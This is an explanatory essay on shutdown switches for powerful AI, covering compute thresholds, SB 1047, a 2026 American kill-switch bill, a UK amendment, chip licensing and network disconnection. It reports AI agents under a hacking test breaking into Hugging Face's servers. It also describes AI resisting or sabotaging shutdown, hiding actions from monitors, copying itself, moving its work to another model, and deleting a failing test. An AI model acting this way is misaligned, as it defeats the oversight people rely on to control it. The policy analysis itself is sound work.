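| An AI has robots built without a cut-off | Partly | The new robots, and the AI that ordered them |
| An AI tries to do without human labour | Partly, while it depends on robots with a cut-off | Coerced workers and machines that are not robots |
| Software shuts down a grid or disables medical devices | Not at all | The whole harm |
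| An AI pays, deceives or blackmails people into causing harm | Not at all | The whole harm |
| Agents break into computers and take data | Not at all | The whole harm |
| An AI gains control of a company or government that depends on it | Not at all, unless its power rests on robots | Control through software and people |

The protection in the fifth row might matter more than everything else in the table, because it concerns human extinction. It is also the least certain, since almost every country would have to fit the cut-offs and keep them working for decades. The protections in the first two rows need much less cooperation. One country can protect its own factory workers with stop buttons even if no other country does.

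## Which computers would count as sufficiently powerful?

A rule that could have stopped the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion would have to cover computers, but hardly anyone wants a compulsory shutdown switch in every laptop. The law therefore needs a threshold, which could be based on the number of operations used to train a model, the speed of a single chip, the combined speed of many chips, or the money a developer spends or earns. Who needs a switch depends on the measure and threshold chosen, and the thresholds proposed so far differ by factors of thousands.

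### Operations used in training

A developer can estimate training compute with a short formula. For a language model of the usual design, the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, applies the formula to Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

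6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion = about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two proposals with lower thresholds, which would reserve larger training runs for an international laboratory. One starts at 10²³ operations and the other at 10²⁴. California's legislature chose 10²⁶, a thousand times the lowest of these thresholds.

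The developer knows how much computation it used. A cloud company that rents out the chips can work out an upper limit from how many the customer used and for how long. Anyone else has to rely on what the developer publishes, and many developers keep these details secret.

Even the developer may not know which operations to count as training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that a regulator would have to settle. Companies now train models partly on text that other models wrote, so should the total include the operations used to write it? If a run fails and is restarted from a saved copy, does the wasted work count? If a model goes on learning after its release, does every operation it performs count as training? Two American states could answer differently and disagree about whether the law covers the same model. Developers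 would prefer whichever answers kept their models under the threshold.

The bigger problem for a shutdown rule is that a training threshold doesn't cover the hardware that runs the finished model. Training Llama 3.1 405B took thousands of chips, but running it takes far fewer. Stored at eight bits per parameter, the model takes up 405 gigabytes. The H100, a data-centre chip made by NVIDIA, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so six can hold the parameters and an ordinary server with eight can run the model. A regulator who knows that the model passed the threshold still doesn't know which servers are running it.

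### California's bill and the governor's veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047, would have applied a shutdown rule to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training, the model, and all copies and modified versions that the developer controlled. The rule did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

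The bill also set a hardware threshold, which covered operators of clusters with very fast links between machines and a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have needed the ability to shut down everything that customer was using to train or run models.

Critics had complained that cheaper computing would eventually push ordinary models over the training threshold, so legislators added the $100 million condition. But the condition might have excluded too many models. At 8-bit precision and half its maximum speed, an H100 needs about 28 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a run of that size costs more than $100 million only if the chip costs more than $3.56 an hour. Several cloud companies were charging less than that in 2025. The bill required a state agency to revise the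 number of operations every year from 2027, but adjusted the dollar figure only for inflation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that size is a poor guide to danger in both directions. Smaller, specialised models might turn out as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and the public would have a "false sense of security". Meanwhile the bill would apply strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anybody used the system in a high-risk setting. (Rules based on use are a separate candidate for the scope.)

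That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, although it beat many of the largest models at mathematics and coding. A few months later its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. These results support Newsom on capability, but skill at mathematics doesn't measure danger, so they don't show that small models are as risky as the largest ones of the same date.

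Newsom wanted regulators to evaluate a system's actual risks, but nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who also reject training compute as a trigger, warn that if the law applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. Osogami criticises compute thresholds too, but concedes that nobody has a better measure yet for risks to human survival. A shutdown switch on the largest models is still useful even if a few dangerous small ones lack it, provided that legislators don't assume they have dealt with the small ones.

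### The speed of one chip

A regulator can measure hardware directly to determine which machines need a cut-off, but a chip's speed depends on the length of the numbers it processes. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Manufacturers tend to quote the highest figure. NVIDIA's data sheet for the Jetson T5000, a computer for humanoid robots, lists 2,070 trillion operations per second, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip many zeros.

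At 8-bit precision without skipping zeros, the H100, a data-centre chip, is nearly four times as fast as the T5000, a robot's computer, which NVIDIA lists at 517 trillion operations per second. The table uses this measure throughout. Comparing 2,070 with 989 would wrongly suggest that the T5000 is twice as fast, because those two figures are measured differently.

| Chip or module | Typical use | Trillion operations per second (8-bit, no skipping) | Speed relative to an H100 | Number needed to exceed 16 H100s |
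|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Data centre | 4,500 | 2.3 | 8 |
| H100 | Data centre | 1,979 | 1 | 17 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | Gaming computer | 838 | 0.42 | 38 |
| Jetson T5000 | Robot | 517 | 0.26 | 62 |

The gaming card's figure is a quarter of the 3,352 trillion that NVIDIA advertises for 4-bit numbers with zeros skipped. The card's figure halves again if it keeps its running totals at the higher precision that suits training. Some robots carry more computing power than the T5000 provides. NVIDIA offers a computer for surgical and humanoid robots with an added workstation graphics card. Together they reach 5,581 trillion by the advertised measure, or roughly 1,400 trillion by the table's, which is about 70 per cent of an H100's figure.

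The United States set a per-chip threshold in October 2023, when it tightened its limits on chip exports to China. Each chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so quoting the speed at a different precision doesn't change the score much. The main threshold was 4,800. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, an RTX 5090 about 6,700, and a T5000 about 4,100. A shutdown rule with the same threshold would therefore cover the RTX 5090, a gaming card, but not the T5000, a computer used inside humanoid robots.

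A per-chip threshold is the easiest kind to check, because all chips of one model are alike and a laboratory can test a sample. But it doesn't limit how many chips someone can connect. A hundred T5000s would each be under the export threshold, but their combined speed would equal that of 26 H100s. They would lose much of that speed waiting for data from one another, because the links between them are slower than those in a data centre. A room of slightly faster chips with better links would lose less, even if each chip were still just below the threshold.

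### Sixteen chips in one place

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would measure clusters instead. Its researchers expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. Any cluster faster than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors could monitor it.

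The 16-H100 limit comes from the draft treaty's two training thresholds. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval, and runs above 10²⁴ would be banned. At 8-bit precision and half of maximum speed, 16 H100s reach the lower threshold in 7.3 days and the upper one in two years. An owner just under the limit could therefore train small models freely, but would need more than two years to train a banned one. The limit would also affect hardly any hobbyists, since few individuals own that many H100s.

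A limit below 16 H100s would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, a range that already includes the limit of 16. They call their numbers guesses and say the limit might have to fall to eight.

SB 1047 set its hardware threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second, which at 8-bit precision is about 50,000 H100s, more than 3,000 times MIRI's limit. The bill named no precision, and at 16 bits the figure would be 100,000 H100s. The thresholds differ mostly because they serve different purposes. California wanted a few very large developers to be able to shut down their systems while they continued building, whereas MIRI wants to stop anyone from training a more capable general model.

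An owner could try to evade a cluster limit by spreading the work across many sites. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each could reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations in about a week if they shared data perfectly. The draft treaty counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough links, or work together on one job over a network. The hundred sites would therefore break the treaty, but inspectors would have to discover that they were connected. Scher and colleagues also cap a cluster's memory at 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, to make distributed training harder.

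Read literally, the memory cap would also cover some groups of robots. A T5000 has 128 gigabytes of memory, so eleven of them in one building exceed the cap, although together they are slower than three H100s. According to NVIDIA, companies building on this family of computers include 1X, Boston Dynamics and Amazon Robotics. A factory with eleven humanoids that each carry a T5000 would therefore contain a cluster that has to be in a monitored data centre. Scher and colleagues probably did not intend this, since they want to preserve useful applications such as self-driving cars, and a drafter could fix it with an exemption.

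The cluster limit also does little about models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times what the treaty would allow, to train the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. But OpenAI compressed the finished model to fit on one 80-gigabyte chip, so it also fits on a single T5000. The draft restricts only further training of models whose parameters are already public, on the premise that nobody can stop people from using them. Requiring a shutdown switch on a dangerous model that is already running would take a different rule.

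### Telling AI chips from other chips

All these hardware lines are harder to draw because AI chips are not sharply distinct from other chips, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The MIRI draft defines AI chips as chips designed primarily for AI, but also includes hardware that people can effectively repurpose for it.

People who think the distinction is workable point to the chips' design. Training a language model mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, and data-centre chips devote much of their area to circuits for this. They also have fast memory and fast links to neighbouring chips. An inspector can find these features in a chip's specification. Supporters add that the distinction doesn't have to be perfect, because laws often draw arbitrary lines. A speed limit, for example, is useful even though driving one mile an hour over it is hardly more dangerous than driving at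 it.

Their opponents reply that video games, weather forecasts and simulations of molecules use the same arithmetic, so a chip that blocked only AI work would need the sort of lock that Doctorow criticises. They also expect manufacturers to design chips that fall just short of any limit, as NVIDIA has already done. After the American export limit of 2023 covered its RTX 4090 gaming card, the company soon released a slightly slower version for China.

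The table gives both sides some support. In raw speed, the RTX 5090 is within a factor of two and a half of the H100, a data-centre chip that came out less than three years earlier. If speed alone defined an AI chip, ordinary buyers would soon own AI chips. The two differ more in memory, with 32 gigabytes on the RTX 5090 and 80 on the H100, and the RTX 5090 lacks the H100's fast links to other chips. A definition that included memory and links would separate them better today, although consumer hardware may gain both if people want to run large models at home.

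Scher and colleagues try to avoid arguments over what a chip was made for by counting the total speed of all chips that someone could set up for AI. This rule is harder to evade, but it would also put some unexpected places over the limit, such as a gaming café with 38 RTX 5090s where no one has trained a model.

### Why a fixed line loses its meaning

Compute matters to a regulator only as a stand-in for what a model can do, and the relation between them keeps changing. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, the cluster limit would have to shrink at the same rate:

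- Now: 16 H100s
- After one year: 5.3
- After two years: 1.8
- After three years: 0.6
- After four years: 0.2

The last figure is less than the speed of one RTX 5090 or one T5000, so the limit would then cover individual gaming computers and humanoids, even if neither had become any faster. The estimate of threefold progress is uncertain. The original study gave a range equivalent to halving the necessary operations every five to 14 months, which would bring the limit down to 0.2 of an H100 in between two and a half and seven and a half years. The threefold estimate is also an average, and a single invention could suddenly make a limit too loose. The same study estimated that the design now used in nearly all language models was worth about two years of ordinary progress by itself.

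Scher and colleagues do not want governments to monitor home computers. Instead, they would ban much of the research that makes training more efficient. This ban would be far more intrusive than a shutdown switch, and the need for it shows how much their cluster limit depends on training not becoming more efficient. Without the ban, governments might have to monitor or restrict consumer hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) puts the technology for doing so in its lowest category of readiness, which means that there are not even working prototypes.

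Progress can also make a fixed threshold cover too many models. As developers build bigger models, more models exceed any given number of operations, including some well behind the best. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators would then spread a small staff over many harmless systems. A regulator might therefore need to raise the threshold to focus on the leading models and lower it to catch efficient new ones.

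Developers also now use much more computing while a model runs. Models such as o1 do better on many tasks when they have longer to work on the answer, and the training total doesn't include this computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to contribute about as much as training does to the abilities of leading models, at least for now.

The obvious remedy is a second line for the operations used in running a model. Osogami gives four reasons why it would be hard to set:

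- Researchers know much less about how ability grows with running time than about how it grows with training, and the answer varies with the task and the model.
- Several people can run the same agent in parallel without knowing about one another, which raises the chance that one copy finds a dangerous shortcut.
- An agent can save its results for later use, perhaps by a different agent, so nobody can say where one run ends and the next begins.
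- An agent that learns from its own work is training and running at the same time.

A hardware limit partly avoids these problems, because it restricts how much computing an owner can do per second, whatever the purpose. But 16 H100s is a generous limit for running a model. Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly two operations per parameter, or about 810 billion operations, for each token it produces. At a tenth of their maximum speed, 16 H100s could produce about 3,900 tokens a second, enough for nearly 400 agents at ten tokens a second each. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. So a limit that makes a forbidden training run take two years would still let someone run a comparable number of agents without monitoring, although on a weaker model than the ones OpenAI was testing.

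### What the developer spends or earns

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the threshold on the company rather than the model. In their example, the law would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. The AI Kill Switch Act would also single out the largest developers.

An auditor can check a company's spending from its accounts without deciding what counts as a training operation. The list of companies also changes more slowly than the list of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. A rule based on company spending would cover a small model such as o1-mini, or a system that combines hundreds of small models, because of who made it.

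Spending thresholds also have loopholes. A company can argue about which projects count as advanced AI, or split the work between affiliates unless the law adds their spending together. A revenue threshold is worse at catching new companies, since a start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a powerful model before it sells anything. California's later law on frontier AI, SB 53 of 2025, applies its heavier duties only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A start-up with no sales would escape those duties even if it spent enough to meet a spending threshold.

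A spending threshold also applies to an owner rather than a machine. That works for a rule requiring developers to keep a shutdown switch for their own services, because they know where those services run. It doesn't help with the home computer among the test cases, whose user may have spent nothing on research, or with published or stolen copies of a covered developer's model.

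## How could powerful computers be shut down by order?

A threshold determines which computers or companies a shutdown rule covers, but an order to shut them down also needs someone who can carry it out. That could be a developer, data centre staff, a chip manufacturer or network engineers in dozens of countries. A wider order reaches more copies of a dangerous model but also interrupts more unrelated programs.

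| Level | Who acts | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI service | The developer or host | Minutes | Copies that other people run; all other programs |
| Data centre | Staff in the building | Seconds for a power cut, longer for an orderly stop | Copies in other buildings |
| Chip | A regulator and the chip's manufacturer | Hours to weeks, depending on how long a permission lasts | Chips without the mechanism |
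| Network | Network operators, possibly in many countries | Under an hour for one country; nobody has tried it worldwide | Every computer, but cut off from the others |

These times start when somebody decides to act. Noticing the danger and agreeing on the order can take much longer.

### Stopping the AI service

A developer that runs a model for customers keeps many copies of it on its servers, and software checks each customer's account before passing requests to a copy. The developer can block one account, refuse all requests, or end the programs that run the model. Other programs on the same servers keep running. This is the most selective way to stop a model, but it relies on a company that may lose a lot of money by complying.

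U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would turn this ability into a legal duty. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the U.S. Congress record lists it as H.R. 9917. Lieu's office published a draft dated 13 July, which covers a company only if it meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing, or operates something that includes such a system.
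- It offers that system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous calendar year.

A cloud company that hosts another firm's model can meet all three conditions, because the draft covers whoever operates the system as well as whoever built it. A company that only publishes a model's parameters for download probably doesn't meet the second condition. The $100 million is measured at the going rate for cloud computing, so a model might drop out of the definition when computing gets cheaper, without becoming less capable. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, which could correct this.

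Covered companies would need the technical means to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving an operation that depends on it to a safe backup or an earlier version.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident", which means one of the following:

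- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The last of these is very broad. If someone asks an agent to repair a program and the agent deletes the test the program keeps failing, the agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so ordering the model to be shut down over a deleted test would be hard to defend. But the definition leaves a lot to the Secretary's judgement.

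The draft also excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could exclude the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were taking OpenAI's own test of their hacking ability. A government lawyer could answer that Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test, and the draft partly supports this by defining red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. The draft is dated eight days before OpenAI announced its models' part in the attack, so the exclusion was probably not written with that case in mind. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by stating that activity on other people's computers is not part of a test.

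An order would go through these steps:

1. The company becomes aware of an incident and has 15 days to report it.
2. The Secretary, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and decides whether a covered incident has occurred.
3. The Secretary orders a proportionate response, which may be a complete shutdown.
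4. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's parameters and records, notifies users as far as practicable, and confirms that it has obeyed. Officials then verify this by audit, inspection or other means.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to petition a federal appeals court. The request to the Secretary doesn't suspend the order, and it fails automatically if the Secretary doesn't decide within five days.

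The reporting deadline could cause the longest delay. A company that discovered an attack by its own agents on 21 July could lawfully wait until 5 August to report it, although the victim might alert the Secretary sooner. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over any AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the draft the Secretary can act only after an incident. Since concealment and sabotage count as incidents, the Secretary could still sometimes act before anyone was hurt.

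A company that disobeyed an order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, and other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. The higher penalty would ruin a company that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could pay it and still make money by keeping its model running. The Attorney General could also sue, and a court order would be much harder to treat as a business expense.

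The draft doesn't expressly require companies to rehearse a shutdown or to keep the stop mechanism separate from the model. An agent with wide access to a company's servers might be able to interfere with a stop command that passes through them. The Secretary could add these requirements by rule, following the example of factory emergency stops. The draft also requires CISA, within 180 days of enactment, to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems.

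The House has not voted on the bill. PolicyRisk (2026), which tracks legislation, lists no roll-call votes but shows at least eight representatives joining as cosponsors between 1 and 5 October.

California Governor Newsom has also returned to the subject, two years after vetoing SB 1047. Chen (2026), in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*, reported on 19 September that an executive order from Newsom calls for an expert panel to develop new AI safety measures. A panel can design a kill switch, but developers don't have to follow its advice until the legislature or a state agency acts on it.

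### Closing a data centre

Cutting off a data centre's electricity from outside usually doesn't stop it. Batteries take over at once, and diesel generators start soon afterwards. Somebody inside has to disconnect the backup supply too, and many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button that does this, for use in a fire. Staff can also shut the servers down in sequence, which takes longer but lets other customers save their work. Or they can switch off only the servers that run the dangerous model.

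The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed ministers to order powerful computers to be shut down. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed it with the support of eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, he worked on it with a campaign group.

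Under the amendment, regulations could let a minister order the shutdown of a whole data centre or of particular AI systems in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise an important computer network, and that this posed a "catastrophic risk", such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. The minister could therefore act before a likely disaster happened. Because the test always requires a compromised network, it would not cover an AI that helped someone make a deadly virus without attacking any computer.

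The amendment also applies only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. A model still in private testing would not be covered, even if its agents broke out of the test as OpenAI's did. The American draft might cover such a model, since it applies to a covered company's AI systems and does not require each one to be on sale.

Sobel's amendment deals with preparation better than the American draft does. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment they needed to comply, set up a secure channel for the minister's orders and hold regular emergency exercises. Before reopening, they would have to report on what had happened and take measures to prevent it from happening again. Failure to meet these requirements would be a criminal offence. The minister would have to explain each shutdown order to Parliament within seven days. If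 ministers enforced the rules by closing premises or turning off systems themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. The text sets no deadline for a shutdown, but operators would at least learn from the exercises how long one takes.

MPs debated the amendment on 16 June 2026. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Sobel's argument that the government can regulate data centres because they are in Britain, mostly in Greater London. In the same debate Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, warned that a hostile state could use the mobile-network modules in imported devices as kill switches. She also said that a foreign government's decision could disrupt services in Britain, and gave the example of the American order in June that cut foreigners off from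 an Anthropic model. The US government already has more power to stop an AI model that runs in American data centres than Sobel's amendment would have given British ministers.

The power evidently did not pass the Commons, because Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed it again in the House of Lords in September. He called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere.

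This objection is stronger against the idea that one country could halt AI than against the amendment, which concerned particular systems in an emergency. If a model in a London data centre were attacking the power grid, closing the data centre could end the attack even if other models kept running in Virginia. The objection would be stronger if the model had already copied itself abroad.

UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes a government amendment to the same bill that would also let ministers direct the operator of an essential service to stop using, remove or disable goods or services from a supplier that endangers national security. A minister could perhaps use this to make a power company disconnect an AI service. The model would keep running for everyone else, and the minister would normally have to consult the power company and the supplier first.

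Another government amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes a new clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. These descriptions suggest that the government wants to investigate AI companies but has not accepted a duty to build a shutdown switch.

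### Disabling chips

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that governments can control computing hardware more easily than data or algorithms, because nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a program and only a few companies can make the fastest chips. One of their ideas is the renewable certificate that HotHardware described. A chip without a valid certificate would stop or slow down, and the manufacturer could administer the system for a regulator.

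Sastry and colleagues also suggest that a risky training run could require the consent of several parties, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. They present these mechanisms as possibilities that need more research, and warn that attackers could exploit a badly designed one.

Chips that need a renewable licence would stop when it expired, even if their owner had disconnected the data centre to block a stop signal. James Petrie worked out a version of this, called offline licensing, in a 2024 paper on export controls. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages it, would disable the chip unless it had an up-to-date licence. The owner could bring the licence in by hand, so the chip would never need an internet connection.

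Petrie thinks manufacturers could add offline licensing to some existing chips within a year through a firmware update. The chips would need to have secure memory, check that new firmware is genuine and block a return to older versions. Public documents suggest that NVIDIA's H100 meets these requirements. Someone with physical access to a chip could still defeat the licence check, but Petrie expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

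How quickly the chips stop depends on how long each licence lasts. If a data centre with 100,000 H100s has just received one-week licences when the regulator refuses to issue more, its chips can still perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming 8-bit precision and half of maximum speed. That is more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. With one-day licences, they could perform about 8.5 × 10²⁴, or roughly a quarter of that model's training. Refusing licences can therefore interrupt a training run that takes months, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted only a week, so one-week licences might not have expired until it was over.

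Some parts of such a system already exist. AI chips check the manufacturer's signature on their firmware, and an H100 can use a built-in secret key to prove its identity to a remote computer. Intel has sold server processors with certain features locked until the customer paid to activate them. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced optional software that lets data centre owners check where their chips are.

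No manufacturer is known to sell AI chips that need a regulator's permission to keep working. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned NVIDIA about alleged security risks in a chip it made for China, the company said that its chips have no kill switches and should not have any. It argued that such switches would help hackers and hostile states. This position also helps NVIDIA sell chips abroad, since few governments would want to depend on hardware that Washington could disable. But the security risk is real, as the hijacking of thousands of home robots showed.

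The more ambitious proposals are still designs. In 2025 Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues described a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", in which a separate processor would check what an AI chip is doing against agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect the chip and the processor from tampering. The device could in principle block a forbidden training run while permitting other work, which a plain cut-off cannot do. But Doctorow's objection to locks that block selected programs would apply to it.

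### Disconnecting the network

The internet is made up of tens of thousands of networks, each with its own operator. A network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and they pass the announcement on. If the operator withdraws the announcement, other networks no longer have a route to that network.

Governments have disconnected whole countries by ordering internet companies to withdraw their routes. When Egypt's companies did this in January 2011, most of the country's networks disappeared from the internet within about half an hour. One provider, Noor, stayed connected for several more days. In October 2021 Facebook accidentally took itself offline in a similar way. It was unreachable for about six hours, partly because the failure also disabled tools its engineers needed to fix it.

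In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the American research organisation RAND compares three last resorts for a scenario in which a rogue AI has already spread across many countries. The first is to shut down the internet worldwide. The second is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. The third is to release specialised software that fights the AI.

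Vermeer finds that shutting down the internet would be difficult and might not defeat the AI. Nobody has authority over the entire internet, and its designers built it to route traffic around failures. Independent operators in many countries would therefore have to act together, probably against the wishes of some of their governments. A shutdown would also do very serious damage to everything that relies on the internet. He considers neither alternative reliable, and he recommends more planning and international coordination before any such emergency.

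Disconnecting networks could still hamper an agent that depends on stolen accounts or a model hosted elsewhere. But a copy of the AI in a large data centre would keep all its chips and could continue its research or write new attack programs until the connection returned. Engineers would have to find and remove every copy before reconnecting the networks, and coordinate that search without the internet.

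### Why an order may miss some copies

An order to stop an AI model has to reach every copy, whereas a robot is one machine in one place. New copies can be made quickly. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is common in data centres, could transfer the 405 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B in about five and a half minutes, or 4,000 times in the 15 days that the American draft allows for an incident report.

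Developers can make copying a model much slower by limiting how fast data can leave their systems. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it does this for the systems that hold its most protected models. At 10 megabits per second, a file of 405 gigabytes would take nearly four days to transfer, which gives staff a much better chance to notice and stop it. An order to shut down a model is therefore more likely to work if the developer has already restricted outgoing data.

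Controlling hardware also helps because a copied model needs a machine to run on. A typical laptop can't hold a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, so an escaped copy could use only a limited number of machines. Smaller models can run on many more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fits on one 80-gigabyte chip and could be copied over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection in under two hours.

#### One model with several operators

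Copies of the same model often run in several places. Suppose a developer runs a model on its own servers, two cloud companies also offer it, and a bank has a private copy. An order to the developer would stop the copy on the developer's servers, but it would stop the others only if the developer had kept some control over them by contract or software. Under the American draft, the Secretary could also send an order to either cloud company that earned enough from the model. The draft wouldn't cover the bank, because the bank doesn't offer the model to anyone else.

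An agent can outlast the model that directs it because its instructions, notes and passwords are ordinary files, separate from the model's parameters. If the developer cuts off the model, someone can connect the same files to a different company's model, and a well-prepared agent might do this by itself. The new model may refuse or do the work badly. But an order that stops one model doesn't necessarily stop the agent's work, so the operator also has to cancel the agent's passwords and halt the programs it has started.

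#### Hardware already sold

A law can require new chips to include a cut-off, but it can't add one to chips people already own. Petrie's firmware update would help only on chips whose owners install it, and the owners a regulator most wants to control have the strongest reason not to.

The share of computing without a cut-off would shrink as people bought new chips. Suppose that every AI chip sold from now on has a cut-off, that the world's total AI computing power doubles each year, and that the old chips all keep working. After three years, the old chips would provide only an eighth of the total. But if algorithms also kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the old chips could then do work that would take 27 times as many of them today, so they could train more dangerous models than they can now.

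Some chips would fail or become too expensive to run in that time, and a government could phase them out faster by buying them back or requiring owners to register them. Registration is realistic for a company with 10,000 H100s in one building but much harder for gaming cards, which people resell without telling the manufacturer.

#### Open-weight models

With an open-weight model, like the one on the home computer in the five test cases, a government may have nobody to send the order to. The developer may not know who has downloaded the model, and SB 1047 excluded downloaded copies from its full shutdown requirement.

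A government could still order websites to remove the parameters and cloud companies to stop running them. This would prevent many new downloads and cut off users who have no powerful hardware of their own. But people who already have the file could keep using and sharing it. The American draft requires the Secretary, when revising its definitions, to consider how companies make their models' parameters available. That could bring more publishers of open-weight models under the law, but it would not give them a way to shut down copies people have already downloaded.

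### What a coordinated halt requires

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis rate the technology for controlling consumer hardware as unready. They also consider what governments would need for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI activities. Most of this would have to be done in advance. Governments would have to track sales of AI chips and inspect data centres to know where the chips are. They would have to oversee the factories that make new chips, so that nobody could build a secret stock to replace the monitored one. They would also need ways to check what the chips are doing, and to keep dangerous models and the methods for training them from spreading.

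A shutdown order depends on inspectors knowing where powerful computers are and what they are doing. If inspectors don't know that a warehouse contains 1,000 H100s, they can't tell anyone there to turn them off. If they know about the warehouse but can't see what its chips are doing, they have to choose between stopping everything and trusting the owner's description.

The parts of a halt also need different amounts of time. Inspectors can visit a large data centre with today's technology, and its staff can disconnect the power the same day. A licence system for existing chips might take a year if Petrie is right. More secure hardware would require new designs, then years of sales before most chips had it. A government that waited for an emergency would only be able to inspect data centres and have their power disconnected.

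The halt also has to be international if it is meant to stop AI development and not just one attack. Otherwise, a developer whose data centre closes in one country could continue in another with a copy of the same model. Even with full cooperation, governments could not reliably withdraw parameters that are already public, so they would have to decide before a model's release whether it needs an off-switch.

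## What would be harmed if powerful computers could be switched off?

Stopping a robot mostly affects people nearby, but a data centre's customers may be anywhere. One building can hold a hospital's records, a bank's payment system and a grid operator's forecasts as well as the AI model that officials want to stop. A rule that covers general computing therefore has drawbacks that a rule for robots largely avoids, and some of them arise even if everyone behaves well.

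### When many computers stop at once

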